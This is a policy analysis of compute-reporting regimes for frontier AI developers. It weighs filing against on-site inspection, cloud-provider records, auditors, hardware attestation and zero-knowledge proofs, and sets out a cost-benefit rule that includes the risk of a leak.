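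ARI borrowed the reporting schedule from American securities law. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. For each of four categories of research, they would report auditable measures such as the share of compute used for autonomous work. They would also report how much of that work people had checked, and whether the reviewers had enough time and information to review it properly.

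Under the blueprint, developers could add their own estimates of how much human labour the AI systems had replaced, but only as a supplement to measures that an auditor can check. Suppose a developer spent 20 million chip-hours on experiments in one quarter, and AI agents used 12 million of them without human direction. An auditor could check the autonomous share, 60 per cent, against the chips' logs. Now suppose the agents completed 3,000 tasks. They replaced 12,000 hours of work if a researcher would have needed four hours for each task, or 36,000 if a researcher would have needed twelve. The developer's logs would not show which estimate was right, so the developer could choose whichever suited it.

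The autonomous share of compute also has weaknesses. It depends on what counts as autonomous work, and ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator. The share could also stay at 60 per cent while the agents became much better researchers. Even so, a record of it could help explain the recent fall in loss. If automated research caused the acceleration, the share should have risen at about the same time or shortly before, whereas there would be no particular reason to expect a rise if OpenAI was only catching up on delayed work.

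A thief would learn less about the size of a developer's projects from a percentage than from a total, since 60 per cent could mean 12 million chip-hours or 12,000. But they would still learn how heavily the developer relied on AI researchers, which a rival would want to know.

ARI's confidentiality terms address part of this risk. The filings would be confidential, with security controls that match their sensitivity, and Freedom of Information Act exemptions would protect trade secrets. Developers would publish summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish an annual report combining the companies' figures. The blueprint does not limit secondary use, restrict sharing between agencies or set a date for deleting the filings.

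Developers would keep the detailed records themselves. If the regulator had questions about a filing, it could inspect those records or send an accredited outside examiner. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for honest mistakes that they corrected or for a truthful disclosure alone. That last protection would help with the fear of retaliation, but it would cover only penalties under the blueprint.

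### Whether a filed record has changed a decision

The American survey of January 2024 was the first real opportunity to find out what regulators gain from such records. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the Biden administration was about to make developers share important information, including safety test results, with the Commerce Department. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before companies released them. The companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so officials would have struggled to compare results.

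The early answers may have been mostly about plans and had little to do with compute, because as of July 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. The survey may have influenced the department's proposed rule that September, for example its estimate that no more than 15 companies would have to report, but the rule was about reporting rather than the safety of a particular model.

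The European notifications are newer, and the European Commission could not enforce the duty to send them until August 2026. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders could learn from this list which models the Commission had classified, but not whether a compute figure had led officials to ask a question, order a test or accept a developer's argument that its model was harmless.

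Confidentiality makes it especially hard for the public to see when the records have helped. An official might read a European notification, notice that the coming model is much larger than its predecessor, and persuade the developer to test it for longer. The official could not publish the figure, and the developer would have little reason to mention the conversation, so the public could not tell this case from one in which nobody read the notification. Leaks, however, often become public whether or not the regulator wants them to.

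A regulator could report each year, without revealing any company's figures, how many filings it received, how many led to questions or examinations, and how often it then changed a classification or a threshold. If only a few developers file, it might have to combine several years of data so that readers could not guess which company was involved.

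## Ways to collect less or keep it safer

Officials can make most of their decisions with a notice or a total figure, so the simplest protection is to collect nothing more. A regulator that needs more detail can store it carefully, leave it with the developer, or have a cloud company or an auditor check it. Researchers are working on ways for a developer to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else, but these are not ready for the largest models.

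### Notices and ranges

A developer still has to count its compute to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, so a notice saves less work than it seems to. But the count can be rough. A developer with a total of 3 × 10^26 could be off by a factor of two and still correctly report that it is above 10^26. The main drawback is weaker oversight, since officials cannot tell which of the models above the threshold are the largest.

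Reporting a range is a compromise. The table shows what a thief could learn about the 40,000-chip run from different kinds of filing if they guessed the model's size using the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter.

| What the developer files | Total compute | Guess at the model's size |
|---|---|---|
| A notice | At least 10^26 | At least 0.9 trillion parameters |
| A tenfold range | 10^26 to 10^27 | 0.9 to 2.9 trillion |
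| A threefold range | 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 | 0.9 to 1.6 trillion |
| A figure of 1.2 × 10^26, accurate to 30 per cent | 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.8 to 1.1 trillion |

The tenfold range would tell a rival about as much as one of Epoch AI's most confident estimates, which span a ninefold range.

Ranges work well for setting thresholds if their edges match the thresholds a regulator might adopt. With an edge at 10^27 and none at 5 × 10^26, officials could count the models above the first figure but not the second. Ranges could also be enough to decide how closely to supervise each developer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, sketches a regime that sorts models into risk tiers by training compute.

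Reporting in ranges is weakest near the boundaries, where a developer unsure which range applies will be tempted to choose the lower one. The regulator could require developers to choose the higher range whenever their estimate's margin of error crosses a boundary.

### Filing later or less often

If developers filed their totals only after releasing a model, the regulator's files would contain no plans for anyone to steal. But officials would be unable to arrange tests before the release. A regulator could instead ask for a notice with a rough completion date before training, and for the total after release.

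Before it hands over the record, a developer could file a hash of it, a short code calculated from the contents, so that officials can later detect any change to the figures. Even a tiny change to the record produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record. When the developer hands over the record, officials recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one on file.

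Hashing a total on its own would not hide it. There are only 90 two-digit figures for each power of ten, so a thief could hash them all and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer would have to add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose using hashes on a much larger scale. Devices on a data centre's cables would hash everything that went in or out, and an auditor could later demand the original data. They have not built the device, but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

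Annual filing would require less internal review than quarterly filing, but a developer could plan, start and finish a 90-day training run between filings. The think tank IAPS said in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that even quarterly filing could miss a sudden breakthrough, and it wanted the Commerce Department to be able to request reports at other times. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register each model before deployment and check their entries twice a year.

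Tying filings to events would avoid both problems. A developer would file twice for a single run, with a notice before training and a total after release, instead of eleven times as under the Commerce proposal. It is hard to decide when an idea becomes a plan that the developer must report, so the European guidelines call for an estimate before the large pre-training run starts.

### One form for several governments

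McKernon and colleagues also want national registers to follow international standards, so that developers do not have to prepare a different entry for each country. A common form would remove much of the duplicated work, but only if governments agreed on what to count. For example, the total for the student model described earlier is more than ten times as high under Casper and colleagues' proposal as under the European Commission's rules. A form could list training, data generation and the teacher model separately and let each government add up the parts it counts, but this itemised form would reveal more than a single total if it leaked.

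Governments can use the same reporting form without each holding a copy of every filing. Under the Great American AI Act draft, state attorneys general could choose to receive all the non-public information generated by the Act's transparency, auditing and verification rules, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Her office presents this as a strength because other governments could enforce the law if one failed to, but it also increases the risk of a leak. If ten states opted in, eleven governments would hold the files. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be 42 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent if only the federal government held them.

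It would be safer for one agency to keep the file and answer other agencies' questions, such as whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations. IAPS recommended that the Commerce Department write criteria for what it shares and with whom, and suggested sharing some groups of reports only for a set period.

### Securing what the regulator holds

With an encrypted portal, a developer scrambles its file before sending it, and only someone with the regulator's private key can read it. If officials keep the key on a separate device, an intruder who copies the server can't read the files. This adds little to the developer's burden and does not weaken oversight. The protection fails if the intruder controls an official's computer while the file is open.

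A regulator can also divide the record between systems, storing totals separately from security descriptions and lists of experiments. Officials who only set thresholds would then have no access to the more sensitive files. Storing developers' names separately from their figures would achieve little, because the industry is so small that a thief who found an unlabelled total of 10^27 operations could probably guess whose it was.

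An access log shows who opened a file and when. In a typical tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that this protects only what is in the log, and that the surrounding system must ensure every relevant event is recorded. Access logs would do more to discourage secondary use if developers could see them. A developer might then discover that a procurement office had opened its filing shortly before negotiating a contract.

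A fixed deletion date limits how long the regulator holds data that could leak. At a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak, deleting a file after one year instead of ten reduces the total risk from 9.6 to 1 per cent. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires deletion but sets no date. The date could depend on how long each item stays sensitive, so that plans, for example, are deleted when the model is released.

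The American chemical-security programme shows why the date matters. Mitch and colleagues note that the law behind the programme expired in 2023, after which CISA could no longer enforce it. But the plants' security plans were still in the agency's reporting tool during the January 2024 break-in.

A regulator that deleted its records would also have to delete backups and any copies it had shared. Deletion makes it harder to study trends or investigate an old under-count. The regulator could keep a hash of each record and require the developer to keep the original, so that officials could later check the original against the hash.

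Finally, the law can limit how officials use filings. A statute could let only named officials see them, and only for named purposes, as American tax law does for tax returns. It could also let developers sue over violations. These limits would add no paperwork for developers, but they would not stop a thief, and a rule that was too narrow could prevent officials from acting on a serious danger they found by chance.

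### Inspection compared with filing

If officials inspect a record at the developer's offices, the regulator has no copy to lose. The only extra work for the developer is hosting the visit.

| | Filing | Inspection on site |
|---|---|---|
| Copies outside the developer | At least one | None, apart from inspectors' notes |
| Regulator's staff | Can read the record when they have time | Must travel, and must understand the record on the spot |
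| Comparing developers | Easy | Difficult without taking notes |
| Changing the record later | Difficult, because the regulator has a copy | Possible, unless the regulator holds a hash |
| Secondary use | The developer may never know | The developer sees who came and what they asked |

The last row shows an advantage of inspection that has little to do with hackers. Officials can reread a filed record for a new purpose without the company knowing, which they can't do if they have to visit the company to see it.

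Rules that rely on inspection work only if the inspections take place. Mitch and colleagues studied American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that companies often fell short when there were no independent checks. Under HIPAA, the health-privacy law, officials at first relied mainly on companies' own assessments. When officials began to audit a sample, they found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that a sample of them had not consistently implemented the required controls.

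HIPAA enforcement has also had too few inspectors. The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was 60 at one point, while the law covered more than a million organisations. AI regulators have far fewer companies to visit. If two inspectors spent two weeks on each of the roughly 30 models expected to exceed 10^26 operations by early 2027, the work would take 120 person-weeks, or fewer than three full-time staff. At 200 models in 2030, the regulator would need about 17.

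Finding people who can judge whether a developer has left out a training run or overstated its safety work may be harder than paying for their time. The draft Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the centre, up from $15 million.

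A developer that expects a visit can tidy its records or coach its staff. Unannounced visits reduce this risk, and officials already use random, unannounced audits under HIPAA. A regulator could also require the developer to file a hash of its records every month, so that inspectors could detect later changes. The hash would not reveal errors that were in the records from the start, so inspectors would also need bills or chip logs.

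Regulators can combine filing with inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to report performance indicators and security events, then sends inspectors to those with repeated or serious problems. An AI regulator could similarly collect a total for each model and inspect the itemised record only when the total looked odd.

Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime produced the best security, because too little public data existed on the regulated companies' performance. The regimes also check safeguards such as passwords and fences, not accounts of compute use. The evidence therefore supports having some independent check more strongly than it supports any particular kind.

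### Cloud providers as record keepers

Cloud providers already have much of the information a compute regulator wants. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers keep records of customers' compute use, check what developers tell the government, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers could share information with officials only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or when officials asked about a particular developer.

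The paper describes two ways for a provider to estimate compute:

- From the bill: apply the hardware formula to the rented chips, with an assumed utilisation.
- From the hardware: use the chips' own performance counters, or measurements of network traffic and power, to estimate how much work they did.

The bill for the 40,000-chip run shows 86.4 million chip-hours. At 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, that is between 6.2 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 operations, so the government cannot tell from the bill alone whether the run passed 10^26. It probably could from hardware readings, which would also show if a developer had understated its utilisation.

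The provider also has to decide which customers to check. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer needs about 60,000 H100 chips, running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. With the peak speed the European Commission uses for that chip, the same calculation gives about 38,000. A provider that checked only customers with 60,000 or more chips would therefore miss the 40,000-chip run.

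Providers can usually see how heavily a customer uses their chips without seeing what the customer runs on them, so they may have to guess whether the customer is training a model. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

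The proposal adds little work for developers and little new risk of a leak, because the provider already holds the data. But the largest providers compete with some of their customers, so they should learn no more about those customers than they need to run the service. Developers could also split a run between providers. If the 40,000-chip run used two providers in turn, each might see only 6 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers look at how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, and share some information with each other in a way that protects privacy.

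The proposal is weakest when the developer owns the data centre, as Google often does, or has close financial ties to the company that does. Both sides benefit from fast AI development, so they have unusually strong incentives to collude on a false report. Heim and colleagues want more outside scrutiny in these cases and suggest protecting whistleblowers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its data centre to serve customers while the whole site is training one model.

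An electricity meter might show that a site is training a model when the developer says it is not. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the regular rhythm in power use that training produces as thousands of chips repeat the same step together. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators had disguised as serving customers but not otherwise hidden, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best of eight hiding strategies concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, that strategy also required about two to four times as much compute for the same result. Officials would still need other data to work out the total compute used.

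### Outside auditors

An auditor could check a developer's full accounts and tell the regulator only whether the reported total was right. The developer would have to pay the auditor and answer its questions, but the regulator would not need the itemised record or as many specialists.

Three American schemes involve outside auditors, though none specifically requires them to check compute totals. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, who would check whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says auditors would have sufficient access to company materials and would report to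 CAISI, which could revoke their licences if they failed to stay independent. State attorneys general could choose to receive every audit report.

The third scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December.

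Since these auditors will visit the companies anyway, adding a compute check should cost less than creating a new inspection service. However, each auditor is one more organization that holds the companies' secrets. If the same firm audited four of the six companies, one break-in could expose all four. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers and taking away only their conclusions.

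Audit quality is another concern, because an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset that developer. Audits may also rely on weak checks, as has happened in the payment-card industry. Mitch and colleagues describe tests of the scanning tools that companies use to show they meet that industry's security standard. Some tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses could still receive certificates. There may also be too few auditors. Delays in the federal programme that approves cloud services led some agencies to use unapproved ones.

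### Attestation by the hardware

Hardware attestation replaces some of the trust in people with trust in chips. A processor signs a statement about the software it ran, using a key that the machine's operator cannot reach. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a working version for language models with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. It works roughly like this:

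1. An auditor asks the developer to run a particular operation, such as training a model on a certain dataset. The request includes a one-time challenge, which prevents the developer from reusing an old answer.
2. The developer's machine runs the operation in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed environment whose memory the developer cannot read or change from outside.
3. The software inside calculates hashes of the model, the data and the settings. If the dataset is too large for the protected memory, it hashes each item as training uses it.
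4. The processor and the H100 carry out the operation, and the H100 supplies signed evidence of its own configuration.
5. The software hashes the results, and the Intel processor signs a report that ties all the hashes together.
6. The regulator checks the signatures with Intel's and Nvidia's help. It can confirm what ran without seeing the data or the model.

To prove that a run stayed below a limit, the software would also have to count operations and include a yes or no in the signed report.

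Common operations took less than 11 per cent longer. For the 40,000-chip run, an 11 per cent increase would cost about $19 million, far more than the paperwork is likely to cost. The $19 million excludes any cost of using the protected mode itself, because Chantasantitam and colleagues aimed for low overhead compared with ordinary confidential computing.

The system is a prototype. Its security depends on Intel and Nvidia having built their chips correctly, and it does not protect against physical attacks or side channels (clues, such as timing, that can reveal a secret key). These weaknesses matter most when the developer owns the data centre and can open the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation cloud companies sell today and a version that could resist a government with physical access to the chips.

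Another approach is to keep a signed record of every training step and check it by repeating a random sample of the steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested this on models with up to 2 billion parameters and found that training took at most 1.19 times as long. If 1 per cent of the steps are repeated, a developer that falsified 100 steps would have about a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and one that falsified 500 would have a 99 per cent chance. But the verifier needs the finished model, which is far more valuable than a compute record. If the model's weights are secret, an auditor would have to do the checking inside the company.

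### Proving that there was no other training

A perfect record of one training run does not show that the developer did no others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how a data centre could use compute accounting to show that it hosted no secret runs. The data centre would record what every chip did, let a verifier check the entries, and then show that too few chip-hours remained for another run.

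Suppose a developer had 40,000 H100s available for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. At 60 per cent utilisation, a secret run of 10^26 operations would need about 46.8 million chip-hours. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove that it used at least 39.6 million chip-hours for something else and that it had no chips elsewhere.

Checking the entries could mean rerunning parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, which *Mechanisms to Verify* calls "a tall order".

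Future chips could count the compute themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes giving each AI chip a secure companion processor that can verify claims about the chip's work and block a run that would exceed a limit. *Technical Options* suggests that these processors add up all the earlier work that could have contributed to a result. Otherwise, a developer could reset the count by passing off the results of one run as outside data for the next. The chips would reveal very little to a regulator, but manufacturers would have to build them and developers would have to replace the chips they own.

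### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle prove that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations while hiding the model, the data and the exact total. Unlike hardware attestation, this would not require the regulator to trust the chips.

Proofs of training take too long to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on a small image-recognition network. If the one-trillion-parameter model trained on 60 million tokens per step, it would need about 342,000 steps. Proving them at 15 minutes each would take almost ten years, and each step of such a large model would take much longer than that to prove.

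Liang and colleagues avoid this by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts text, instead of proving something about its training. The developer first commits to the model's weights, using a code much like a hash, and the auditor then chooses the text. Because the developer cannot change the model after seeing the text, it cannot train the model specially for the test. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

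A zero-knowledge proof of a model's loss could let a regulator collect verified loss figures without seeing the weights, but it would not show how much compute the developer used. For verifying compute totals, zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use than attestation, and both are less practical today than checking cloud bills or sending an inspector.

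## How a regulator can weigh burden and leak risk against oversight

A regulator should ask for an extra item of information only if the improvement in decisions will outweigh the work of preparing the item and the risk of a leak combined. American and European law already test reporting duties for burden, usefulness and proportionality, but none of these tests specifically requires officials to estimate the harm a leak would cause.

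### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when a US federal agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the President's office. The regulations, in eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), define two terms that OMB weighs against each other:

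- **Burden** is all the time, effort and money that people spend to generate, keep and supply the information. It excludes work they would do anyway, if the agency can show this. A developer that already logs its chip use for its own planning might therefore have a small burden.
- **Practical utility** is the "actual, not merely the theoretical or potential" usefulness of the information. It depends partly on whether the agency can process what it receives in time to use it.

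The agency must also show that it has chosen the least burdensome method that works and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. It has to support its burden estimate with objective evidence, which is difficult for a new subject. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) found that the agencies it reviewed mostly relied on existing data, such as past figures, but a regulator of AI compute has almost none.

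OMB normally rejects a form that companies must file more than four times a year or answer in less than 30 days. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal required quarterly notices and gave companies 30 days to answer questions, which put it exactly at both limits. Its 14-day deadline for correcting incomplete filings might have needed a special justification. The department planned to add the AI questions to an existing approval for its industrial surveys, so they might have received less scrutiny than a new form.

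Under the Act's regulations in the eCFR, an agency that wants to collect trade secrets must show that it has procedures to protect them, but it does not have to estimate how often those procedures fail or how much harm a failure would do. Two other provisions could increase the risk of a leak. OMB discourages promises of confidentiality that needlessly prevent agencies from sharing data, and sharing creates more copies. It also discourages agencies from making companies keep most records for more than three years, but that limit does not apply to the agency's own copy.

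The Act has less effect when a statute specifically requires a collection, because OMB must then accept that the collection is necessary. The Act does not apply to state governments. The Niskanen Center's *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues that public consultation under the Act rarely helps but causes enormous delays, so agencies postpone or abandon collecting critical information. It still credits OMB's reviews with large cuts in unnecessary burden.

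### Cost-benefit review and proportionality

Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules, according to Robinson in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The assessment can include the expected cost of a leak, but officials can leave it out. The Commerce Department classed its proposal as significant under the order and described the data as extremely sensitive, but its Federal Register notice gave no dollar estimate for the cost of a leak or for the benefits.

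An order from the White House (2025) restored the 2003 version of OMB's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. That version recommends a break-even analysis when officials cannot price a benefit: they calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The same order requires agencies to eliminate ten existing rules for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2025). A reporting rule could therefore pass a cost-benefit test and still fail because the agency was unwilling to repeal enough existing rules.

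European courts ask whether a measure is proportionate. Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, describes a 2024 ruling in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing trade secrets was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". Applied to an itemised compute record, the test would have three steps:

1. Would the record help the regulator do its job?
2. Could the regulator get the same result in a way that harms the company less, such as inspecting the record at the company's offices?
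3. Is the remaining harm reasonable given what the regulator gains?

The second step is useful because it makes officials consider alternatives. But a court can complete all three steps without estimating the chance of a leak, and it may assume that a duty of confidentiality will keep the record secret. Gauci thinks the main danger is too much secrecy. He wants companies to prove that disclosure would cause specific harm, and experts to examine sensitive material in secure facilities. He cites the European Medicines Agency's expert committees as a model, though hackers stole companies' documents from that agency in 2020.

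### A rule that includes the cost of a leak

A regulator can put burden and leak risk into the same calculation by asking for one more item only if:

*V* > *B* + *p* × *L*

- *V* is the yearly value of the decisions that the item improves, compared with what officials would have decided without it.
- *B* is the added yearly cost of the work, for developers and officials together.
- *p* is the added yearly chance of a leak. It excludes the chance that someone steals the same information from the developer.
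- *L* is the loss if the item leaks, beyond what the thief could have learned from public sources.

Suppose that requiring itemised records from all covered developers would add $2 million a year in compliance work and a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak that causes a $500 million loss. These figures, like the others in the comparison below, are illustrative. The expected cost of a leak is $5 million a year, so the records must be worth more than $7 million a year to justify the requirement. If the yearly chance of a leak is 5 per cent, they must be worth more than $27 million a year.

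The burden estimate matters less than the leak estimate in this example. Doubling the burden would raise the required value from $7 million to $9 million, while doubling the chance of a leak would raise it to $12 million. A regulator that studied only the burden would miss most of the cost whenever the yearly chance of a leak was above 0.4 per cent.

Officials can add misuse to the calculation in the same way, by multiplying its probability by the loss it would cause. If they keep a record for several years, they should add up the expected loss for each year. For a compute total, the yearly loss falls quickly as the figure goes out of date.

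### Comparing four designs

The table applies the rule to a notice, a total figure and the two ways of handling an itemised record. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, except the loss, which is in millions of dollars per leak.

| What the regulator asks for | Added work | Added yearly chance of a leak | Loss from a leak | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.1 | 1% | Close to 0 | 0.1 |
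| Total figure, on top of a notice | 0.4 | 1% | 20 | 0.6 |
| Itemised record kept for inspection, on top of a total | 3 | 0.1% | 500 | 3.5 |
| Itemised record filed with the regulator, on top of a total | 2 | 1% | 500 | 7 |

Requiring a notice or a total figure is easy to justify. If finding a developer that officials had overlooked is worth $1 million, notices would need to reveal only one such developer every ten years to be worthwhile. If totals led a regulator to raise its threshold and exempt ten low-risk models, developers would save about €14 million at The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million per model.

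Inspection costs $1 million more than filing because officials have to travel and developers have to host them. It is still cheaper overall because only inspectors' notes and memories can leak, and under the table's assumptions these are a tenth as risky as a file. To be the better choice, filing would have to lead to decisions worth $3.5 million a year more than inspection does. Filing might do so because filed records are easier to compare.

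Inspection could lose its advantage as the number of models grows. At these leak risks, it is cheaper than filing only if its work costs less than $4.5 million a year more. A regulator might need 17 inspectors by 2030, who would cost about $4.25 million at the roughly $250,000 per post that California's Department of Justice budgeted for staff and consultants. The extra cost of inspection would be below $4.25 million, because some inspectors would replace people who would otherwise read filings.

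### Why the loss is hard to price

The loss depends on who gets the record. If a developer loses $500 million because a domestic rival copies its research plans, and the rival gains $400 million, the country loses only $100 million, because the rest is a transfer between companies. On that basis, the itemised record in the example would need to be worth $3 million a year instead of $7 million. The country might lose more over time, though, if developers did less research because they expected rivals to copy it.

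A hostile state's gain from a leaked record does not offset the developer's loss. The total loss could be well above $500 million if the record helps that state's military or intelligence services. A regulator therefore needs to estimate the chance of a leak to a hostile state separately from the chance of other leaks, and there is very little evidence for either estimate.

Developers know most about what their secrets are worth, but they have a reason to exaggerate that value, and a regulator that wants the data has a reason to understate it. The same problem arose with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades that helps the SEC and the stock exchanges police the markets. The exchanges wanted to limit how much they would owe brokers if the data leaked. The trail's operating company hired the consultants Charles River Associates to study the question, according to a filing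 under the CAT NMS Plan (2020).

Charles River identified eight ways to steal and profit from the data, and estimated how likely and costly each would be. It found that most would be rare because they were difficult, unlikely to pay well, or both. But the exchanges also argued that some unlikely breaches could cause losses large enough to bankrupt the operating company. The study supported limited liability, as its client wanted. The brokers' trade association replied that whoever controls the data should bear the risk. Some brokers also feared that a thief could work out their trading strategies, much as a rival might work out an AI developer's research plans. The SEC rejected the proposed limit in 2021.

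The study is still a useful model because it broke a vague fear into specific cases that others could dispute. An AI regulator could publish similar scenarios without revealing secrets and invite developers and security experts to challenge them. The regulator could also fund such a study itself. The argument about liability matters too, since officials who would not be liable for a leak may give the risk too little weight.

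The trail's running costs were also hard to predict. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the agency estimated in 2016 that the trail would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, about 4.4 times as much. One reason was that trading was much heavier than expected. A similar underestimate in the itemised-record example would raise the cost of the work from $2 million to $8.9 million and the value needed from $7 million to $13.9 million.

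### Why the benefit is just as hard to price

The value of saving developers unnecessary work is fairly clear, unlike the value of preventing a disaster. Suppose a disaster caused by AI would cost $1 trillion. A record that cut its annual probability by seven in a million would be worth $7 million a year, enough to break even in the example. Nobody can measure such a small change, so a supporter of reporting can justify almost any form by assuming a reduction of that size.

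Opponents can do the same with leaks. If a stolen record increased the chance of the same disaster by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $1 billion, twice the figure in the example. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of any argument that counts remote disasters on only one side. It can also ask which decision the record would change, and how that decision would make a disaster less likely.

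### Three policy positions

Supporters of wide reporting think that officials cannot know in advance which details will matter, and that even a small improvement in oversight of a very dangerous technology is worth a great deal. Casper and colleagues add that reports make companies more careful with their own accounts. Besides its proposed filings on automated research, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants records of hardware, and its *Our Priorities* calls for large data centres to report so that the government can track computing clusters. Supporters of wide reporting would raise *V* in the rule.

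Supporters of **minimal reporting** accept that officials need to know whom the law covers, but doubt that a breakdown of compute would change what officials do next. They can cite Americans for Responsible Innovation's own *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), which advised officials to select developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading developer's plan to turn the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. Since none of those laws requires a compute total, a federal version that kept their terms would require a notice at most. Supporters of minimal reporting would assign a lower value to detail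 and higher values to *p* and *L*.

**No reporting.** Supporters argue that the government can learn more by testing models than by counting the operations used to train them. ARI's letter cites agreements that the Commerce Department's CAISI signed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national-security risks. On this view, if officials already know the few companies that matter and can test their models, even a notice has little value and gives officials another legal means of pressuring companies they dislike. Supporters would therefore set *V* close to zero. But companies can decline voluntary tests, and outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are if the White House does not publish its testing framework.

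In their study of AI security rules, Mitch and colleagues similarly think the choice between strict regulation and voluntary cooperation should depend mainly on how dangerous officials believe AI to be and whether market incentives are enough to control the risk. Both questions affect *V*, and a better estimate of paperwork can't settle either one.

### Whether the ranking survives

To rank the designs, a regulator also has to assume what each is worth. Suppose a notice is worth $1 million a year, a total figure adds $3 million, and a filed itemised record adds $10 million. An inspected record adds $9 million instead, because inspectors miss some of what they would find in a file. Both itemised designs include a notice and a total. The table shows each design's yearly benefit minus its cost, in millions of dollars, compared with no reporting.

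| Change in assumptions | Notice | Total figure | Inspected record | Filed record | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 6.3 | Inspected record |
| All benefits ten times as high | 9.9 | 39.3 | 125.8 | 132.3 | Filed record |
| Leaks five times as likely | 0.9 | 2.5 | 6.0 | −14.5 | Inspected record |
| Both of these changes | 9.9 | 38.5 | 123.0 | 111.5 | Inspected record |
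| Itemised detail worth a tenth as much | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 | −2.7 | Total figure |
| Loss from a leaked itemised record cut to $100 million | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 10.3 | Filed record |
| No benefits | −0.1 | −0.7 | −4.2 | −7.7 | No reporting |

A total figure is better than a notice in every row except the last. The choice between filing and inspection depends much more on the assumptions. Filing becomes the better choice if all the benefits are more than 3.5 times the assumed values, if the loss from a leak is below about $220 million, or if the yearly chance of a leak is below about 0.44 per cent.

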